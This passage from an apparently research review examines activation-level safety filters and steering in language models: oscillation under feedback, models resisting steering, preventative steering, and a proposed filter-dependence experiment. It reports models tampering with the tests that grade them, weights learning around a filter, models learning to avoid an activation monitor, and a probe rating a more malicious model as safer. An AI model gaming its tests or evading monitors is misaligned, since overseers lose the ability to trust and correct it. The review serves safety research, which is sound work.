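Suppose the rule ignores the running average and raises the probability of steering by K for each standard deviation the score falls. The score's average distance from its resting level is then multiplied by φ − gK at every token. With φ = 0.5, K = 1 and g = 0.3, this factor is 0.2 and the score settles smoothly. With g = 1.2, the factor is −0.7, so the score alternates above and below its resting level in shrinking swings, as the cart did when its time step was too long.

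Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the simplified loop is stable if 0 ≤ φ − gK < 1 and the running average doesn't have too much influence. Their experiments used K = 1, so the first condition holds only if g is no larger than φ. The proof also assumes that the probability of steering stays strictly between 0 and 1. A change of one standard deviation in the score moves that probability by 1, so the rule must often reach one of the limits, where it either always steers or never does.

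In this model, a simple switch can oscillate forever. Suppose φ and g are both 0.5, s₀ is 0, and the rule steers whenever the score is 0.5 or lower. Constant steering would bring the score to 1, and no steering would let it fall to 0. With the switch, the score ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, and the rule steers every other token. The cart's simplex filter chatters in the same way, because neither available action can hold the system at the switching point. If the correction shrinks to zero at the threshold instead of switching off abruptly, the score in this model settles unless each correction affects the next score too strongly. This chattering is therefore more likely with fixed-size steering than with an activation-level filter that makes the smallest correction.

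### Repetition and drift in steered text

No study from 2026 appears to have measured such oscillation directly, either as steering that switches on and off from token to token or as swings in a classifier's score. The available evidence is about text quality.

Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions. They compared three ways of choosing which tokens to steer: at random, whenever the score was below a threshold, or by their rule with a running average. In the table, repetition measures how often three-token sequences recur.

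| Tokens steered | How chosen | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Random | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | Threshold | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| 50% | Running average | 23.9 | 0.01 |
| 80% | Random | 39.9 | 0.09 |
| 80% | Threshold | 27.8 | 0.03 |
| 80% | Running average | 26.5 | 0.02 |
| 100% | — | 41.2 | 0.09 |

Rapidly switching steering on and off seems to do little damage to the text by itself. When the random rule steers half the tokens, steering switches on or off at about every second token, yet the perplexity of 30.2 is slightly below 32.1, the midpoint between no steering and constant steering. How many tokens the rule steers, and which ones, matters more.

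Feedback also improved the steering. In a separate test with half the tokens steered, choosing those tokens at random reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Choosing them by the current score alone reduced it by 0.21, and using the running average as well reduced it by 0.24, with the lowest perplexity of the three. If the loop oscillated, the effect wasn't strong enough to cancel these benefits.

These experiments included several safeguards that may have hidden a problem. After steering a hidden state, the method restored its original length, limited how far it could point in the steering direction, and made the model less likely to repeat tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that restoring the length under random steering cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The problem it describes is drift rather than oscillation: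 steering can move hidden states away from those the model normally produces, especially when it is strong or accumulates over many tokens.

Steering only when necessary also reduced repetition in longer conversations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them towards honesty or compassion. One method added the same vector to every token. Two others acted only when a linear probe placed the hidden state on the wrong side of a threshold. Over conversations of five or ten turns, the first method led to a lot of repetition within and between turns, while the two selective methods led to substantially less and kept the wanted behavior.

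Both selective methods are designed to make larger corrections than a minimally invasive filter would. One moves the hidden state to a target well beyond the threshold, and the other reflects it across the threshold, which at the standard setting is twice the smallest correction. Krstic's filter for the cart uses the same doubling to keep a margin from the wall. The result therefore supports selective steering, but it doesn't show how text would change if a filter kept returning the hidden state exactly to the threshold.

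Long texts can drift even without steering. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model wrote a long sea story by repeatedly continuing its own text, while steering controlled the strength of the storm. The story drifted under every generation method, so steering alone can't explain the drift. But steering seems to have added other problems. Incoherent language increased most with constant steering, and the model began to write like a chat assistant almost only when steered.

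### A model that starts its answer again

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a large model steered off topic sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

The experimenters used sparse autoencoders to choose what to steer towards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. For each test, they picked a feature unrelated to the question and boosted it at every token the model generated. They set the strength so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average.

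In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

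Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, then scored each attempt. An answer counted as resistance if its last attempt scored higher than its first. This measure misses cases where a model returns to the topic without explicitly restarting.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all its answers counted as resistance. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. The five models differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't show which of these produces the behavior.

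The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. When the experimenters steered Llama 3.3 70B with vectors made from random Wikipedia article titles, the model's resistance rate was 3.6%. In tests at ten steering strengths, resistance was most common slightly below the usual setting. Stronger steering made the text repetitive, and the model recovered less often.

### Reacting to the text or resisting the steering

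The model might restart because it has read its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% when it answered the same questions with steering on throughout. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect that steering has changed its hidden states.

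A second control tested whether the on-topic text a model writes after a restart is enough to keep it on topic. Across 447 episodes, the steered model's answers scored 8.7 for relevance when it had no prior text. When it continued an on-topic passage of the same length as the text after the original restart, its continuation scored 30.4. The text it had written after its own restart scored 54.5.

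McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from active resistance or from the wording of the restart, which may guide the model better than an ordinary passage.

Selection may also explain part of the remaining half. The paper defines an episode of resistance as a restart that improved the answer, so the third group would contain only successes, while the second group includes every continuation the model produced. The remaining half is therefore better read as an upper limit on active resistance than as a measurement of it.

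There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to resistance. The experimenters identified 26 features that distinguish answers matching their question from answers to a different one. Switching these features off during steering lowered the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas the rate was 4.2% with similar random features off. The evidence is thin on new questions, where about 12 of 239 answers showed resistance normally, compared with 7 to 9 in each test with some or all of the features off.

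### What pushing back could mean for a safety filter

These results show that a fixed model can undo part of a steering effect without being trained to resist it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this could weaken safety steering, because the model can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. But they tested only irrelevant topics, and leave open whether the same happens with steering on harmful content or honesty.

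Safety steering may give a different result. Boosting a feature for body positions produces text that obviously doesn't answer a question about probability, but a safety correction may produce a sensible refusal or a more honest answer, with nothing in the text to prompt a restart. A minimally invasive filter also changes the hidden state less than steering strong enough to lower scores from about 90 to 30.

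Herbster and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, because they steered Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the highest rate of resistance. Their selective steering kept it more honest or compassionate over several turns, despite instructions to be the opposite. They did not count restarts, so the model may still have resisted occasionally.

If resistance did carry over, an activation-level filter might not detect it. In the experiments on irrelevant topics, the boost was still present at the steered layer when the model returned to the question. Similarly, a classifier at the filtered layer could keep scoring the hidden state as safe while later layers produced the text the filter was meant to prevent, so designers would need to check the finished text too.

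The behavior is also easy to strengthen. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and resistance from 3.8% to 14.8%. An ordinary request to stay focused might therefore interfere with a safety filter if the model treats the filter's effects as a distraction.

Training had a more limited effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of answers that go off topic and then recover. The model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise. They didn't steer the model during fine-tuning, so it couldn't learn which responses work against steering.

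## Language models fine-tuned with steering switched on

A model can adapt to steering only if someone updates its weights while steering is on. Most experiments of this kind steer the model towards a trait its developers don't want, whereas a safety filter would steer it away from such traits. They still show how a model's weights adapt when it is trained with an intervention that is later removed.

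### Supplying a bad trait so that the weights don't learn it

Fine-tuning on sycophantic, malicious or made-up answers can give a model traits that its developers didn't intend. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a remedy called preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They take the model's average hidden state when it shows a trait and subtract the average when it doesn't. They add the resulting persona vector to the hidden states throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it once training ends. Because the steering already supplies the trait that appears in the training answers, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

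Suppose the model fits the training answers best when its hidden state's component along the steering vector is 5, and that component starts at 0. Without steering, fine-tuning changes the weights until they add 5. If steering adds 2, the weights learn to add 3, and that 3 remains when steering is switched off after training. If steering adds 7, the weights learn to add −2, so the finished model shows less of the trait than the original did.

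In the original experiments, preventative steering suppressed traits that models would normally have learned from the data, with little loss of accuracy on MMLU. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an "evil" trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers and had another model rate how evil its new answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the steering vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so disturbing the hidden states isn't enough to suppress it.

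The protection also blocks things it isn't meant to. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so the training data included a harmless habit as well as the harmful one.

| Steering strength in training | "Evil" score afterwards | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

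At the strengths that remove most of the malice, the model hardly learns the capitals either.

Preventative steering worked better when the model was being taught facts. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained the same model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. This raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering away from hallucination after training returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

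They also used steering while training on harmless medical data, which doesn't teach the traits. The finished models scored close to zero for both sycophancy and hallucination, lower than models trained on the same data without steering. As in the −2 case from the example, steering supplied more of the trait than the data required, so training adjusted the weights to cancel the excess.

### A model that looks safer along the vector than it is

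Grant and colleagues checked for the same cancellation in the model's hidden states. Without steering, training on malicious data initially pushes the hidden states further along the "evil" vector. With the vector added, training pushes them in the opposite direction. When steering was switched off after training, the steered model's hidden states lay 7.0 units lower along the vector than the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning had moved them 5.7 units higher.

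The steered model still scored 33.3, while the original model scores close to zero. It had become more malicious even though its hidden states had moved in the direction that normally means less malice. A linear probe that measured only this direction would have rated it safer than the original. The experiment involved no filter, but this score is probably the most worrying number in the study for anyone planning to use an activation-level filter during training.

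Training can evidently teach a model the trait even without pushing it directly along the vector. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the vector, one epoch on malicious data gave a score of 89.6, against 90.0 normally. When they instead forced the signal to point down the vector at every layer, the score was only 0.5.

Some of the malice that remained after preventative steering also depended on context. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, cut the steered model's score for malice from 33.3 to 4.8. The same trained model can therefore score very differently depending on text unrelated to the trait.

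### An audit of refusals

Earlier tests of preventative steering mostly measured the target trait and general ability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured whether the finished models refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the vector for that trait at strengths from 0 to 3. Their main safety test, HarmBench, measures the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer. The table compares no steering with strength 3, and its last column gives the trait's rate at strength 3.

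| Vector and data | Model | HarmBench attack success | Trait remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

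Hallucination steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where every model still hallucinated in over 96% of answers. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs. Someone who measured only hallucination and general ability would have concluded that weak steering had no effect.

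These figures don't show that steering makes models safe. Training on the hallucination data had damaged refusals. Without steering, 61% of attacks on Llama succeeded after training on hallucinated answers, compared with 8% after training on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may largely have counteracted this damage. They don't give attack success for the original models, so it isn't clear whether the steered ones were more or less safe than before training. On XSTest, a different set of unsafe requests, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of requests when their rates on the other benchmarks were near zero.

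Under sycophancy steering, results differed across benchmarks. Llama did worse on HarmBench and better on XSTest. The larger Qwen model's HarmBench score didn't change, and its score on a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), but its unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

Each figure comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so the changes of a few points could easily be chance. Falls of 39 to 85 points on three models are harder to attribute to chance, but the audit has no random-vector control, so it doesn't show that the hallucination vector in particular caused them. Tang and colleagues also chose the steered layers of the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up from the smaller one.

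### The mirror prediction

Preventative steering resembles filter dependence in one respect. The weights adapt to an intervention during training, and the model then behaves differently without it. The drone and docking policies also behaved differently without their filters, but preventative steering is designed to produce this difference.

A safety filter works in the opposite direction from preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights themselves produce less of it. Because the filter supplies the restraint, the weights might never learn any. If so, a model trained behind a suppressing filter would have less restraint of its own than one trained without the filter.

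The one-number example supports the prediction for one kind of suppression but not another. The table shows how much the weights contribute at the end of training if the model starts at 0 and training minimises the squared distance between the steered component and its target value in the training data.

| Change made during training | Data that call for 5 | Data that call for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
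| Add 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Subtract 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Reduce anything above 2 to exactly 2 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting a fixed vector during fine-tuning has the opposite effect to adding it. The weights compensate for what steering removes, so the model has more of the trait once the subtraction stops. It acquires some of the trait even from harmless data, just as adding the vector made models less sycophantic when they were trained on harmless medical data.

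The last row is the minimally invasive filter, where the prediction fails. Once the weights supply 2, supplying more changes nothing downstream, so training doesn't push them any higher. This is action aliasing again, but this time it helps the designer. But the same flat region can also preserve a trait. If the model starts at 4 and 0 would fit the data best, ordinary fine-tuning on that clean data would remove the trait. With the filter on, the later layers receive 2 whether the weights supply 4 or 3.9, so the weights stay at 4 and the trait appears when the filter is switched off.

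This calculation assumes that the training program computes exactly how the filter responds to a change in the hidden state. If the program instead treats the filter as passing every change through, training on data that require a value of 5 keeps pushing the weights upwards without limit. The calculation also ignores other ways of producing the same behaviour. A model held at 2 still fits those data badly, so training can reduce the error by producing the trait in some way that the filter's classifier doesn't measure.

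No published study appears to have trained a language model behind a suppressing filter and then compared it with the filter on and off. Concept-ablation fine-tuning comes close, since it deletes an unwanted direction from the hidden states during training. It has shown promise for keeping unwanted traits from developing, which is evidence against the simple prediction that suppressing a trait during training makes the weights supply more of it. This fits the example, because if the later layers always receive 0, supplying more has no effect on them.

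*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines permanent steering. The experimenters built a steering vector into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model, which weakened the steered behaviour in some cases. Fine-tuning did this through changes outside the steered direction. Across 20 runs, it restored an average of only 0.4% of the original strength along that direction, and never more than 2%. The amount restored also had no significant correlation with how much of the original behaviour returned. So the final row of the table may describe the filtered direction correctly and still be of little use for predicting what the model does.

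### Reinforcement learning behind an activation-level filter

The closest thing to a direct test uses reinforcement learning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them change the code that tests their answers. The models could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by "hacking", Wu and Tang's term for tampering with the tests.

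The filter used a direction in the hidden states that separates sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the work properly. While a model was writing its answers during training, the filter removed any positive component along this direction and left negative ones alone. This is the smallest change that brings the hidden state back across a flat boundary, so the filter is minimally invasive.

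Training with the filter on reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% of test problems to 72.3%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 78.9% to a rate still above 50%. According to Wu and Tang, the models kept hacking because the filter was not used in calculating the weight updates, so training could change the weights in ways that got around the blocked direction.

A version that put the same signal into the reward worked much better. It reduced an answer's reward according to its score along the shortcut direction, much as a correction penalty reduces a robot's reward, and hacking fell to 24.9% and 15.1%. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training against an activation monitor can teach a model to avoid the monitor.

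Wu and Tang also trained models with the filter on and gave them access to the tests only after training. If the filter had stopped the models from developing restraint, these models should have hacked more than unfiltered ones. Phi-4-mini did, at 5.3% against 2.5%, but Llama hacked less, at 1.0% against 1.9%. These differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they don't support the mirror prediction. They don't refute it either, because the filter has little to suppress when models have no opportunity to hack during training. Wu and Tang report one hacking rate for each finished model and don't compare rates with the filter on and off.

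### Steering that the model is meant to absorb

Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers a model during training to teach it a behaviour that should last without steering. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does sometimes. For example, a model that almost never writes for experts will rarely receive a reward for doing so. Steering makes the rare behaviour common enough to reward.

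For each question, the model writes a group of answers at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. An answer's reward is its score for correctness plus a bonus proportional to the steering strength. Training favours answers whose reward is above the group's average.

Suppose each answer earns 1 if it is correct, plus a bonus equal to its steering strength. If all five answers are correct, the rewards run from 0.7 to 1.3 and training favours the most strongly steered answer. If only that answer is wrong, it earns just its 0.3 bonus. The group's average is then 0.8, so training discourages that answer and most favours the one steered at 0.15.

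The model writes its answers with steering on, but training raises or lowers the probability that it would write them with steering off. Because the update is computed without the steering vector, the model can't learn to rely on the vector. A program sets the steering strengths in advance, so the model also can't increase its bonus by influencing when steering acts. This removes one of the incentives that made gridworld agents avoid being overridden.

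Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to explain its answers either for experts or for beginners. Another model rated the level of each explanation, with higher scores for more expert writing. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | Expert target: level | Expert target: accuracy | Beginner target: level | Beginner target: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
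| Reward for the style, no steering | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| Style instructions while writing, removed for the update | 30.5 | 59.2% | 26.1 | 52.9% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

The method in the third row is the same as VSPO except that it uses written instructions in place of a vector, and it achieves very little. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the unsteered model would often have been very unlikely to write the answers produced under instructions, whereas steered answers stayed closer to its usual output. A similar mismatch may explain why recording the filter's actions as the policy's own failed for the pendulum agents in the spacecraft study, since a backup controller's action can be far from anything the policy would have chosen.

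VSPO also helped a model resist false hints from the user, raising its accuracy on questions with a misleading statement from 23.6% to 64.2%. In tests of concise reasoning, VSPO reached 60.8% accuracy using about 2,345 tokens, while a reward penalty on length reached 59.1% using about 2,617.

The method depends on having a good vector, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the behaviours they tested are mostly stylistic. Their results do show that a model trained with steering need not become dependent on it. However, Wu and Tang also left their filter out of the update, and their models still learned to hack. The difference is probably due to the reward, since VSPO rewards the steered behaviour, while the hacking models still earned full reward whenever they got past the filter.

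### A filter-on, filter-off test for language models

A test of dependence could start from Grant and colleagues' set-up, because one fine-tuning run takes only about 15 minutes on a single high-end processor. The experimenters would fine-tune copies of the same model under five conditions:

- no steering;
- an activation-level filter that suppresses the trait;
- the same filter with a correction penalty;
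- corrections of the same size, at the same tokens, in a random direction;
- a fixed vector subtracted at every token, the exact mirror of preventative steering.

Each condition needs both malicious and harmless data, since the one-number example gives different predictions for the two. Part of the test should start from a model that already has the trait, to see whether the filter stops harmless data from removing it. With five random seeds, the basic design comes to 50 runs, or about 12.5 hours of computing. A later version with reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, would allow updates calculated with the filter on to be compared with updates calculated for the unfiltered model, as in VSPO.

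Every trained model then answers the same questions with the filter on and off. The experimenters should record the trait, task performance, coherence, and how often and how strongly the filter acts. Tang and colleagues' results are a good reason to use several safety benchmarks, and the effect of the system prompt is a good reason to use more than one system prompt. The judge has to read the generated text, because the hidden states of a model trained this way may no longer represent what they did in the original model.

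The filter may also slow learning in general, which would look like safety. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions predicted the rate on do-it-yourself questions along nearly the same line for all five. A model that learns less from its data will usually spread less of the trait to other subjects, with or without the filter. Experimenters can save each model at several points in training and compare versions that show the trait equally often on the training subject when the filter is off.

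Comparing conditions at the same rate would also show whether a filter at one layer changes how far the trait spreads, even if the model learns just as much of it. The filter could do this by moving learning to other layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers, unsafe advice spread more readily to other subjects than when they updated only the last three.

Models trained with the filter would count as dependent on it, in the sense that the drone policies were, if they behave worse with the filter off than models trained without it. Suppose that models trained without the filter give harmful answers to 40% of requests, and to 10% when the experimenters add the filter for the test. Suppose also that the filter-trained models give harmful answers to 10% of requests with the filter on. If their rate with the filter off is 60%, training with the filter has made them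 worse on their own, so they are dependent. If it is 40%, they need the filter no more than the other models do, so the filter has hidden the trait without adding to it. If it is 15%, they have learned most of the restraint themselves.

The difference should hold across seeds and exceed any difference in the random-direction condition. If harmful answers stay common with the filter *on* but the filter seldom acts, dependence doesn't explain the result, and the experimenters should check whether the model is gaming the filter or the classifier is poor.
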